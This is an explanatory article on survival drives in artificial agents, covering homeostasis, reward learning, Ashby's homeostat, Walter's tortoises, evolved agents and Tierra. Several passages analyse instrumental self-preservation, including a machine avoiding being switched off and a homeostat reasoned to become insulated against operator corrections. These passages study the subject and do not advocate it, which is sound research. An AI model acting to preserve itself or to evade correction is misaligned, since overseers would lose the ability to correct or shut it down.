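# Survival drives in artificial agents: simulated goals, needs and death

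## Goals, needs and death in artificial agents

Survival drives in artificial agents are the goals, bodily needs and risks of death that researchers give to machines to shape their behavior. An artificial agent is a program or robot that senses its situation and acts on it. Some of these agents are simulated animals that can starve, some are robots with real batteries, and the newest are language models (programs trained on text to produce text) acting in simulated worlds. The subject draws on physiology, the psychology of learning and control engineering. Nearly all of its basic ideas can be shown with one small example.

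### A creature on a grid

A program might simulate a creature on a grid scattered with food pellets. The creature's energy starts at 10 and falls by 1 at every time step. The creature can move one square or eat a pellet on its own square, and each pellet adds 5 energy. When its energy reaches 0, the program deletes the creature.

The deletion is a *simulated death*, after which the creature receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. This definition doesn't require pain or awareness of dying. Energy is what the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called an *essential variable*, a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to survive. Suppose too much energy also does harm, and the designer chooses 10 as the *setpoint*, the target value of a regulated internal quantity. Keeping the energy within a workable range is *homeostasis*. The creature's *drive* is a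 number measuring how far its internal state is from the setpoint. The simplest measure is plain distance, so the drive is 7 when the energy is 3, and it falls to 2 when a pellet raises the energy to 8.

So far nothing makes the creature eat. To change that, the designer can supply an objective, a quantity that the creature's behaviour is supposed to maximise or minimise. A *survival-linked objective* is one whose value depends on the agent's own continuation or internal condition. It could award a point for every step the creature stays alive, or for every unit by which the drive falls. An objective that awards a point for every coloured stone carried to a corner of the grid is not survival-linked, because its scoring rule does not include energy or survival, although the creature still has to survive to carry stones.

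A less obvious survival-linked objective is to keep *surprise* low, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an observation or state. Suppose a model of a healthy creature assigns probability 0.2 to an energy of 10 and 0.001 to an energy of 1. The surprises are then about 1.6 and 6.9 (in natural logarithms), so a creature that keeps its surprise low will keep itself fed. This result depends on the model, because the same objective would favour starving if the model assigned starvation a high probability.

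### Three meanings of "has a goal"

Saying that the creature has the goal of staying fed can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

One meaning of "goal" comes from engineering. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a 1943 paper by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism fits this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement tends toward no final condition, even though its designer had a purpose. The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which its present distance from the goal controls what it does next. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, as Pickering recounts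 in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, and it also describes how feedback can fail. If a machine chasing a moving light overshoots, a stronger signal turns it back, but it may then overshoot further the other way, and after a few growing swings it misses the light altogether. The paper compares this with patients with cerebellar disease, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

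Purpose had a poor reputation at the time because it seemed to require a future cause. Feedback solves this problem because the error that steers the torpedo exists in the present. By this standard, the creature has a goal if it follows a one-line rule to eat whenever its energy is below 10 and there is a pellet on its square. According to Bechtel and Bich's *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (2024), the philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that such an account ignores the larger system that contains the feedback mechanism and is the source of its goals. In a living thing that larger system is the organism, while for the creature on the grid it is the designer, who could change the threshold of 10 at any time.

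Another meaning is maximisation, in which the system selects whatever actions make a stated quantity largest. Many goals can be expressed this way. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, note that a designer can express a goal by attaching a positive reward to the goal state. A maximiser can still behave differently from the one-line rule, which responds to the present error. At energy 6, the rule makes the creature eat the pellet on its square. A maximiser might leave the pellet and get hungrier for a few steps if doing so lets it reach a rich patch before another creature empties the patch.

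In the observer's sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour fits a description of it *as if* it wanted something. The 1943 paper leaves room for this meaning. It says only that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and it concedes that the phrase is vague. The as-if description can differ greatly from the mechanism. If the creature is changed to take in 1 unit of energy per step and burn a tenth of its store, its energy will settle at 10 and drift back to 10 after any disturbance, although no line of the program contains the number 10 or compares anything with it. Physiologists have had the same argument about body temperature. Bechtel and Bich quote Ramsay and Woods, who use "set point" as a metaphor for a system that behaves as if it had one, and contrast them with Romanovsky, who would drop the term and speak of a balance point among many separate processes.

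### Needs and drives

Living bodies regulate themselves with far more machinery than the creature does. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in 1926, building on Claude Bernard's claim that a steady internal environment (the fluids that bathe the tissues) lets the higher animals live independently of their surroundings. Cannon chose the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because the conditions he had in mind vary within limits. By his figures, as Bechtel and Bich report them, human body temperature normally moves between 36.3 and 37.3°C over a day, while a persistent 42 to 43°C is dangerous because proteins in the nerve cells coagulate. Blood glucose normally moves between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre, and serious symptoms appear only at around 45. When glucose is high, the liver and muscles convert some of it into a storage form, glycogen, and when it is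 low the reaction runs the other way. None of this needs a stored target, and Bechtel and Bich argue that Wiener's circle, not Cannon, equated homeostasis with feedback to a setpoint. That is a little odd, because Rosenblueth, who belonged to that circle, had been Cannon's chief collaborator, according to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*. (StatPearls, a medical reference work, credits the setpoint to James Hardy.) Whether an objective uses a range or a setpoint affects how an artificial creature behaves. A creature that loses points only outside the range from 5 to 15 can leave a pellet alone for now at energy 7, but one that loses points for every unit of distance from 10 has an immediate reason to eat it.

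Cannon's theory explained how a body holds steady, but not how an animal learns where to find food. The Yale psychologist Clark Hull offered an answer in *Principles of Behavior*, also published in 1943. Beach (1959), in *Clark Leonard Hull*, thought that perhaps no other book about learning had mattered as much since Pavlov and Thorndike, two pioneers of the experimental study of learning. Hull defined a need as a deficit or excess in the conditions that an organism requires for survival, an idea that Gondra (2006), in *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, traces to Cannon's physiology. Needs give rise to drives, and an animal learns behaviour that is followed by a fall in drive. In the standard example, given in the encyclopedia entry *Hull, Clark L*, a hungry rat learns its way through a maze because eating at the end reduces its hunger, and it learns the last turns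 first because the reduction follows them soonest. Without something like drive reduction to define reward, the theory would have been circular, because a reward would be whatever strengthens behaviour. Hull treated drive as a general energiser that multiplies habit, not yet as a distance from a setpoint, so a well-trained rat with no drive should do nothing. Rats with full stomachs still responded in experiments, which Hull explained by saying that their other drives were still active. Gondra shows that Hull also wavered over whether the animal learns from the need being met or from relief of the sensations that come with it, since food takes time to digest.

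### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning expresses much the same idea mathematically. An agent is trained with rewards to learn which actions bring the largest total reward. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which for the creature means its position, its energy and the positions of the pellets. It takes an *action*, the world moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training is a search for the policy with the largest expected total reward.

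That total normally counts early rewards for more than late ones. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward, so the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the creature earns 1 point for every step in which it is alive to act, and γ is 0.9. At energy 3, with no food in reach, it has three steps left, worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points. Eating a pellet before it dies adds five more steps, and the eight together are worth about 5.70. A creature that never died would collect exactly 10 points, because the weights shrink fast enough for the infinite series to have a finite sum. All the steps from the ninth onward are therefore worth only about 4.3 points, less than the first eight.

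An *episode* is one run of the simulation, from its start to whatever event stops it. Deletion ends the creature's episode. It adds no penalty to the sum, but it stops any further terms from being added. Whether death is worth avoiding therefore depends on the terms that would otherwise have followed.

Q-learning, a standard method, lets a learner take account of an event after which it observes nothing. The program keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it shifts the estimate for the action just taken toward the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. At energy 1 with no food near, any action brings 1 point and then deletion, so the estimate settles at 1. At energy 2 it settles at 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and at energy 3 at 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, the same figure as before. The effect of the deletion spreads backwards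 one step at a time, much as learning spread backwards from the food in Hull's maze. The estimates take many deaths to settle. After each death, the program puts a new creature on the grid and keeps the estimates learned so far, so the policy carries over from one creature to the next.

All of this works for any rewards. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard theory leaves the choice of rewards to the designer. Following Hull, they prefer to measure need as a deviation from a setpoint and to count a fall in drive as the reward.

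### Self-preservation and its look-alikes

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low seems to be taking care of itself, but whether it is depends on why it returns.

If a designer trains a cleaning robot with points for collecting dust and for having a charged battery, its trips to the charger are *built-in self-preservation*, which is self-protection that the agent's objective rewards directly. A robot trained with points for dust alone may still learn to recharge, because it can't collect dust with a flat battery. This is *instrumental self-preservation*, which an agent adopts because it serves some other goal. It requires that the robot's actions affect whether it keeps running, and that its training or planning extends far enough ahead to account for this.

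The robot may also recharge by luck, if the charger happens to stand in the dustiest corner of the flat and the robot's contacts touch it when the robot goes there for the dust. This behaviour only resembles self-preservation. A robot with a fixed instruction to dock at 15 per cent charge is harder to classify. Its engineer certainly meant to protect the battery, and the robot has a goal in the feedback sense, but its behaviour isn't scored against any objective and it will never find a new way of staying charged. On the strict definitions, its docking also only resembles self-preservation.

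On an ordinary evening all four robots roll to the charger, and an observer could not tell them apart. Their behavior differs when circumstances change. Suppose the robots can detect that tonight's cleaning is the last before the owner scraps them, and were trained on such nights. The robot scored on dust alone should run its battery flat in the last room, since it has no further use for the charge. The one with battery points should break off to recharge if those points outweigh the remaining dust. The robot with the fixed instruction docks at 15 per cent as always. If the owner moves the charger to a clean hallway, the robot that went to the corner for dust stops charging.

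A designer can weaken an excessive built-in survival drive by lowering the points the robot gets for charge. An instrumental drive has no points of its own to lower, and the same reasoning that sends the robot to its charger could lead a more capable machine to avoid a person who wants to switch it off. A robot scored on both dust and charge may have both drives, and its ordinary behaviour will not show how strong each one is.

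Four questions bring out these differences in any system of this sort. The first is what counts as surviving. The creature survives as long as its energy stays above zero, so an injury that left its energy unchanged would not count. The second is how survival enters the objective. The creature may earn a point for each step it survives, or survival may matter only because a deleted creature carries no stones. The third is what the agent did, which only a run can settle, because a badly trained creature can starve next to a pellet even under a sensible objective. The fourth is what unwanted self-protection followed or could follow. For example, if a second creature shares the grid, the first might learn to sit on pellets it does not yet need while the other starves. Observing this in a run is a different kind of evidence from reasoning that it could happen.

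## Ashby's homeostat and Walter's tortoises

In 1948 Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could recover its balance after someone reversed part of its wiring. He meant it as evidence about brains. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he asked how a nervous system could be a mechanism and still learn behaviour that keeps an animal alive. His definitions leave out the animal's feelings. He argued that since a live horse and a dead one sell for quite different prices, there should be an objective difference between them. He located that difference in the essential variables, and defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps them within their limits.

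### Four needles and a switch

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that swings like a compass needle. The angle of each needle stands for an essential variable, though Ashby's book calls the angles "main variables". (In a journal note of 1957, which the online archive ashby.info lists, he admitted that he had so far used essential variables as "little more than links" between the environment and the switching mechanism.)

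A wire on each needle dips into a trough of water and picks up a voltage that depends on the needle's position. A vacuum tube turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the needle's distance from the centre. The current passes through coils in the other three units and pushes on their needles. Two settings on each connection fix the direction and strength of the push. Because the needles all push on one another, the combination of settings determines whether they return to the centre or swing outwards faster and faster.

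An operator can choose the settings by hand or have a stepping switch in each unit set them. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the positions from a table of random numbers. When a needle swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to its next position. The switch keeps moving one position every two or three seconds until the needle comes back.

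In one of Ashby's tests, three units formed a ring. Unit 1 acted on unit 2 through a stepping switch, unit 2 acted on unit 3 through a setting that Ashby controlled, and unit 3 always pushed needle 1 in the direction opposite to needle 3's movement. When Ashby pushed needle 1 down, needle 2 followed it, needle 3 followed needle 2, and unit 3 drove needle 1 back up, so the ring was stable.

He then reversed the connection from 2 to 3. Now when needle 1 moved down, needle 2 went down, needle 3 went up, and unit 3 pushed needle 1 further down. The deviation grew with each trip round the ring until the switch began to step. It stopped at a position that reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, which compensated for Ashby's reversal. When he pushed needle 1 down again, needle 2 went up, needle 3 went down, and unit 3 drove needle 1 back up as before.

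The switch kept changing its settings until the needles stayed in range, without any part of the machine detecting which connection was at fault. In a similar test with two units, the machine needed one step after the first reversal and three after the next. Ashby also tied two needles together with a glass fibre so that they had to move as one, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The machine became unstable, stepped, and reached settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again because the new settings depended on the fibre.

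Ashby called this property *ultrastability*. An ultrastable system has two feedback loops. The inner loop acts within fixed settings, as when the needles push one another back to the centre. The outer loop changes the settings whenever an essential variable reaches a limit. The light-chasing machine that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described in 1943 has only the inner loop, so it cannot stop its swings once they start to grow. Ashby made the same point with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects it to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will increase every roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would increase the roll only until its switches began to step.

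### Coming to rest

One could object that the homeostat only settles into rest, as a pendulum does. Ashby himself compared stable machines with pendulums, but he denied that rest meant inactivity. A steam engine keeps working while its governor holds steady, and a muscle under constant tension keeps using energy. He conceded that stability would mean little in an inert system, but argued that in something as active as a brain it implies self-preservation through complex behaviour. This argument applies better to brains than to the homeostat, which has no other work to do when undisturbed. Ashby's more general claim, that isolated systems of this kind move towards equilibrium, was also too strong. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a later commentary, points out that some chaotic systems wander indefinitely.

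Ashby himself listed several more damaging failures. In one, a needle passing through a harmless-looking position releases a powerful spring that drags all the needles away from the centre. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position, because its outer loop responds only after a needle has reached a limit. It therefore needs a margin between the point where the switch steps and the point where real damage begins. Ashby wanted to copy the brain, including its faults, and he replied that animals fail in the same way, which is why traps work and why a stalking cat keeps the scene peaceful until the last moment.

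That reply does not cover everything on his list. A homeostat that adapts to one environment and then to another has to start over when it returns to the first. It also responds the same way to a near miss as to a hopeless setting, because a setting either keeps the needles in range or does not. By contrast, an agent that learns from reward can improve gradually.

### How long random search takes

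Ashby thought the most serious difficulty was the time a system would take to become stable. Suppose a system has N variables, each with probability p of becoming stable in any one second. If all must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/pᴺ seconds. If they can become stable one after another, and each then stays stable, the wait is N/p seconds. If they can all work toward stability at once, and each stays stable after reaching it, Ashby put the wait at roughly 1/p seconds.

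His example has a thousand variables, each with a probability of one half.

| How the variables become stable | Formula, in seconds | Ashby's printed figure | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/pᴺ | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | the same |
| One after another | N/p | about 8 minutes | 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes |
| Independently, side by side | about 1/p | about half a second | 2 seconds |

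The two smaller figures in the book do not follow from its formulas. Even 2 seconds is too short for the last row, because the slowest of a thousand independent searches would take about 11 seconds on average. Corrections of this size are negligible compared with 10²⁹¹ centuries.

Ashby gave a more everyday example using traffic. Someone waiting for ten cars in a row whose number plates end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 will see about ten billion cars first, but only about a hundred (Ashby wrote fifty) if they can wait for a 0, then for the next 1, then for the next 2, and so on. The same arithmetic applies to a machine that needs one group of settings to suit many environments. If a random group of settings has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and finding one that suits a single environment takes a second, then finding one that suits twenty environments takes 3.2 billion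 centuries.

Building a bigger homeostat would therefore not produce a brain. Children do adapt within twenty years, so Ashby concluded that their nervous systems must be divided, at least part of the time, into parts that can adapt separately. However, wholly separate parts cannot represent an organism whose activities depend on one another. In the second edition of the book, Ashby (1960) added that the homeostat was unusual because it connected every variable directly to every other. In ordinary surroundings, many variables stay constant for long periods, as the ground does under a mammal's feet.

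Ashby also imagined putting a homeostat on wheels and setting its limits so that it would look for bright places. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated such a robot and found that adding units slowed adaptation. However, Battle (2015) reports in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* that the original design could keep a simulated robot within range of a lamp.

### Walter's tortoises

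By the end of 1949, William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, had two small robots working, Elmer and Elsie, which sought light without random search. He and his colleagues called them tortoises because of their shells. Six more followed in 1951, and three of these were shown at the Festival of Britain, according to The Grey Walter Online Archive. Walter wanted to know whether a few richly connected parts could produce complicated behaviour, so he gave each tortoise just two vacuum tubes, which he likened to two nerve cells.

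Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, reconstructed the tortoises' circuits from Walter's unpublished notes. A light-sensitive cell turns with the front wheel, so it always faces the way the wheel is driving. In the dark, the steering motor keeps turning the wheel while the driving motor runs at half speed, so the tortoise loops across the floor. A moderate light produces a signal strong enough to close a relay only after the tortoise's two tubes have both amplified it. The relay stops the steering and puts the drive at full speed, which sends the tortoise towards the light. A very bright light needs only one tube's amplification to trip another relay, which restarts the steering and makes the tortoise veer away. If the shell touches something, the two tubes stop amplifying and begin to oscillate about once a second. The tortoise then butts and turns, ignoring any light,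 until it is clear.

The tortoises could recharge themselves because their tubes amplified less as the battery ran down. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp in their hutch. With a fresh battery, the lamp was bright enough to repel a tortoise. With a low battery, the signal from the lamp was too weak to trip the avoidance relay but could still close the relay for approach, so the tortoise drove up to the lamp and into the hutch. There the charger held it still until the battery was full, after which the lamp repelled it again and it left.

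This was the design, but Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever ran with complete success. Long-exposure photographs, which trace a candle on Elsie's back, show her entering the hutch, but they do not show that a low battery sent her there. A BBC newsreel reported that she ran home when her batteries began to fail, but Holland's analysis of the film suggests that someone had disabled the steering to give her a straight path. Walter wrote that most of the tortoises, left to themselves, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch never had a charger.

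Even a successful trip would not have shown that the tortoise was seeking the charger itself, because its circuit has no part that measures the battery or detects the charger. A lamp of the same brightness with no charger behind it should attract a run-down tortoise just as strongly. Walter's institute came close to saying this when it captioned a photograph of Elsie between two candles, explaining that she would circle from one to the other until something else attracted her or she ran out of power. On the definitions applied earlier to the cleaning robots, this behaviour only resembles self-preservation, although Walter did intend it to keep the batteries charged.

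The homeostat is closer to the built-in kind, because its outer loop keeps or rejects settings solely according to its own internal condition. It can also find new ways of staying in range, which a tortoise cannot do. Still, the homeostat has no representation of itself as something that could stop existing, and a needle beyond 45° does it no harm. Both facts bear on the later objection that such machines have nothing at stake. Ashby did not think a machine needed this kind of representation to adapt. He pointed out that a train driver's neurons have no conception of a signal or an accident, yet they stop the train safely.

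### An operator as a disturbance

Two of Ashby's experiments bear on what happens when a person interferes with such a machine. In one, he acted as a trainer, pushing needle 1 and watching needle 2. Whenever needle 2 moved the same way as needle 1, he forced needle 3 past its limit by hand, which made the switches step. After two of these punishments, needle 2 moved the opposite way, as he wanted, and continued to do so in later trials.

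The other experiment used two units. Ashby repeatedly moved needle 1 through a fixed angle, and the movement affected needle 2 through unit 2's stepping switch. Each time needle 2 went past its limit, the switch changed position. After the fourth change, the push from unit 1 moved needle 2 only slightly, and the machine kept that setting permanently.

Judging from its design, the homeostat might also come to resist control, though neither experiment was about this and Ashby reported no such result. Suppose an operator corrects the machine by sending a signal strong enough to push needle 2 past its limit. Each correction would then trigger the outer loop, just as a failure of the current settings does. If the signal passes through a connection that the switch can change, the machine may well end up, as in the second experiment, with a setting that makes the signal too weak to matter. The operator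 could then no longer correct the machine this way, although no one had given it a goal of resisting and no part of it represented the operator.

The machine could not escape the disturbance this way in the training experiment, because Ashby moved needle 3 directly and no switch position could reduce the effect. The disturbance stopped only when the machine did what he wanted. So whether a homeostat becomes obedient or insulated should depend on whether the correction passes through connections that the machine can alter. The machine would also have to keep running through the corrections to adapt to them. An operator who cut the power at the first attempt would meet no resistance, because the switches step only after a needle has gone out of range and only while the current is on.

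## Evolved agents that can starve

A homeostat can keep trying random settings indefinitely, but an animal that did so would often die before it found a good one. David Ackley and Michael Littman of Bellcore built a simulated world in which agents faced the same risk. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), they asked whether a program could learn if natural selection were its only feedback.

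### A world with food, predators and no score

Their agents move about a grid among plants, trees, walls and carnivores. An agent dies if its energy falls too low or a carnivore kills it. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that an agent with enough energy can reproduce, either by copying its genes with occasional mutations or by mixing them with those of a nearby agent. Only agents that live long enough to breed pass on their genes, and no outside formula scores them.

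Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) had to choose many settings themselves when they rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, because the original paper left them out. In their version, an agent holds at most 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 on each move, so a full store lasts 333 moves. Eating one plant fills the store. An agent loses a tenth of its health when a carnivore attacks it or when it walks into a wall. Agents see four cells in each direction and carnivores see six, so a carnivore can spot an agent before the agent spots it. An agent can hide in a tree, but it cannot move until it climbs down. Reproduction requires 60 units of energy and uses 50, so an agent that breeds at the minimum has 10 units left, enough for 33 moves to find food.

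Each agent has two small neural networks, which turn input numbers into output numbers through adjustable weights. Both receive what the agent can see, along with internal readings such as its energy. The *evaluation network* outputs one number rating the agent's present situation. The agent inherits this network's weights, which stay fixed for life. The *action network* determines the agent's next move. The agent also inherits this network's starting weights, but learning changes them.

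At every step the agent compares its new evaluation with the previous one. Learning makes the last move more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rose, for example from 0.4 to 0.6, and less likely if it fell. An agent born with an evaluation network that rates nearby plants highly will therefore learn to walk toward plants, while one whose network rates nearby carnivores highly will learn to walk toward them and will probably leave few offspring.

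Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo define the agent's objective as maximizing its expected lifespan, with a constant reward for every step it is alive. This formula describes something an observer could measure, but the agents never receive the reward. They learn only from changes in their own evaluations. Survival shapes the objective from outside by removing agents whose evaluations lead them to an early death. An agent that avoids carnivores because its evaluation network rates them badly has built-in self-preservation, even though no designer chose the rating and the network doesn't need to represent death.

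Ackley had deliberately looked for the worst possible teacher. "My answer is: death," he told Kevin Kelly, who reports the conversation in *Out of Control* (1994). Death gives an agent feedback at most once, and doesn't show which move was the mistake. An inherited evaluation network instead gives the agent feedback at every step. Unlike the Q-learning creature, which kept its estimates from one life to the next, Ackley and Littman's agents pass on only the weights they were born with, so their offspring don't inherit what they learned.

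### How long the populations lasted

Ackley and Littman ran populations that could both learn and evolve, and others that could do only one. According to Mitchell and Forrest, they measured roughly the average time until a population died out. Populations that did both lasted longest, those that only learned lasted nearly as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The original comparison also included agents with fixed random weights and agents that wandered at random, but it had no error estimates or statistical tests.

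Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo supplied these for their own version, so their figures are not the original ones. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind, ending each trial when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps. Their trials were therefore very short compared with a study that reported effects after more than three million steps.

| Population | Mean survival, in steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
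|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 479 |
| Learning alone | 1,014.6 | 347 |
| Neither, with fixed weights | 905.4 | 133 |
| Neither, with random movement | 863.8 | 132 |
| Evolution alone | 836.9 | 92 |

The three populations that learned, evolved or did both ranked in the same order as in the original. Evolution alone, in the bottom row, surprisingly did worse than wandering at random. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the gap between evolution alone and fixed weights is about nine standard errors. The short trials may explain it, because mutation starts damaging networks at once, while selection needs many generations to spread the good ones. The cap also shortens the recorded lives of the best populations most. About 12 per cent of the trials with learning and evolution still had survivors at the end, against 2 per cent for evolution alone, so the true gap between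 them is probably wider than the table shows.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short ordered lists of if-then rules that learning could adjust. Over this period, that change helped more than adding evolution. Agents with these rules and no evolution lasted 1,149 steps on average, longer than neural agents with both learning and evolution.

### What happens to an inherited goal

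Ackley and Littman found that early in longer runs, the genes that made agents judge food as good stayed much the same across the population, while the starting weights of the action network varied. Agents at this stage had to learn to approach food, and they could do so only if they judged it to be good. Later the pattern reversed. Agents were born approaching food, and the genes for judging it had begun to vary.

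This is a version of the *Baldwin effect*, in which learning helps evolution find a behaviour that later generations have from birth. Mitchell and Forrest illustrate it with a simpler model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual has 20 connections, and only one of about a million possible combinations of settings works. Genes fix some connections and leave others open, and the individual gets 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. An individual born with ten correct settings and ten open ones has 1,024 combinations to guess among, which gives it about a 62 per cent chance of success. Without guessing, having ten correct settings would be no better than having none. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, evolution produced individuals with all 20 connections correctly fixed from birth, but only when it was combined with learning.

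The later stage in Ackley and Littman's world leads to what they called *shielding*. Once agents are born with good habits, a bad evaluation network does them little harm, so selection stops weeding out such networks. A population could lose its inherited liking for food and still keep eating. An observer would see no difference until the world changed and the agents had to learn again from evaluations that no longer favoured food. Mitchell and Forrest caution that no one had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in this world or measured its strength.

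*Out of Control* describes another experiment, in which Ackley edited the genes of successful agents by hand to exploit resources that evolution had missed. The edited agents did better individually, but their populations were always smaller than the naturally evolved ones. Kelly treats this as evidence that what is best for an individual may be bad for its species. That goes a little far, since the edited populations never died out and Ackley was only guessing that they would not last beyond 300 generations. Still, the result suggests that making an evolved agent better at looking after itself may not help its population.

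### Tierra, where programs compete to be copied

Ackley and Littman gave every agent a place for a goal and left evolution to fill it in. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), by the biologist Thomas Ray, describes programs with no such place. In Tierra, Ray's simulated computer, short programs copy themselves and compete for processor time, which he compares to energy, and for memory, which he compares to space. The programs have no reward and do not learn. Ray wrote the first one, 80 instructions long, to do nothing except copy itself.

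To reproduce, this ancestor finds the patterns of instructions that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves a block of memory that long, copies itself into it one instruction at a time, and releases the copy with its own processor. The first reproduction takes 839 steps. Copying introduces random errors, and a background process flips bits anywhere in the memory, so no program can last forever unchanged.

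The memory holds 60,000 instructions, and copies would soon fill it and lock up the system. Ray therefore added the *reaper*, a routine that starts killing programs when the memory reaches a set level, for example 80 per cent full. Newborn programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always kills the program at the top. A program that makes an error may move up a place, while one that succeeds at either of two difficult instructions may move down. Badly flawed programs therefore die early, and the others generally become more likely to die as they age.

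Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray traced one to a single flipped bit, which made the pattern at the start of the ancestor's copying code look like the pattern that marks the ancestor's end. The mutated program measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced an offspring of that length, without any copying code. The offspring could still reproduce because Tierra prevents programs from overwriting one another but lets them read and run one another's code. Its search for copying code continued into nearby memory, and it ran a neighbour's.

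Other programs then evolved that depended on the parasites or resisted them.

| Program | Length, in instructions | How it gets copied |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Immune host | 79 | Runs its own code, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Parasite that gets past immunity | 51 | Runs the copying code of the immune host |
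| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own code and takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Can copy itself only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between two social programs and intercepts control as it passes |

The lengths given are examples, and programs of the same length could behave quite differently. When Ray tested 15 kinds of 51-instruction parasite against an immune host, only one could persist.

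The hyper-parasite comes closest to defending itself. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying code, the hyper-parasite keeps control, measures itself again, and overwrites the parasite's record of location and length with its own. The parasite's processor then makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Ray found that hyper-parasites drove parasites to extinction. This left populations of close relatives, which were likely to evolve cooperation and, after that, cheating.

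By the definitions used for the cleaning robots, this only resembles self-preservation, because the program has no objective that its own survival could satisfy or serve. Evolution in Tierra also doesn't favour long life as such, since a program that survived without reproducing would leave no descendants. The reaper keeps removing individual programs, while the sequence of instructions they carry persists in their copies.

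The parasites did their hosts no direct harm apart from competing with them. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' failed searches counted as errors and moved them up the reaper's queue. In one trial with mutation switched off, Ray started with hosts of 20 different lengths, and only eight lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the trial with the 45-instruction parasite present, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, survived a somewhat longer run.

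Ray wanted his programs to evolve their own standards of fitness. They did to some extent, but he still set the conditions. If every program gets the same processor time regardless of length, short programs have an advantage, and small parasites flourish. When he made time proportional to length, programs in the longest runs stayed near 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800. He also ran Tierra on a simulated computer, partly for safety, because he thought programs that evolved in the code of real machines might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

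### The best reward for staying fed

If evolution can give an agent its goals, one can ask which goals it ought to give. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two quantities that are easy to run together. *Fitness* scores an agent's whole history from outside, while *reward* is the number the agent learns from at each step. The best reward function is the one that leads a learning agent to the highest fitness, averaged over the environments it might be born into:

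r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that the agent produces while learning from reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The formula doesn't require r to resemble F.

In one test, Singh, Lewis and Barto put an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could move, eat or drink, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its thirst returned at random after a drink. Its fitness increased whenever it was not hungry, regardless of thirst. They then searched over reward functions that gave a number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

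The fitness measure counted only whether the agent was fed, but the best rewards in the search also took thirst into account. They rewarded being fed most, and they rated being hungry but not thirsty above being both. Agents that learned from these rewards stayed fed for more of their lives than agents rewarded only for being fed.

An untrained agent rewarded only for food gets no reward until it happens to drink, walk to the food before thirst returns, and eat. Suppose the walk takes ten steps and thirst returns with probability one tenth at each step. Even an agent that drinks and heads straight for the food will arrive before it is thirsty again only about 35 per cent of the time, and an agent moving at random will rarely manage it. A reward for relieving thirst encourages drinking immediately. This is an advantage because the agent has a limited life in which to learn. With unlimited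 time, it could do just as well with fitness as its reward.

The agent in this grid cannot die, and its fitness is only the time it spends fed, but the same reasoning applies if fitness is length of life. The reward that best keeps an agent alive may be a set of appetites and aversions that happened to work in its ancestors' environments, rather than a reward for being alive. An agent with such appetites could work hard to get food and water but be indifferent to an off switch, if no switch had ever affected which of its ancestors survived.

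### Will competition breed self-preserving AI?

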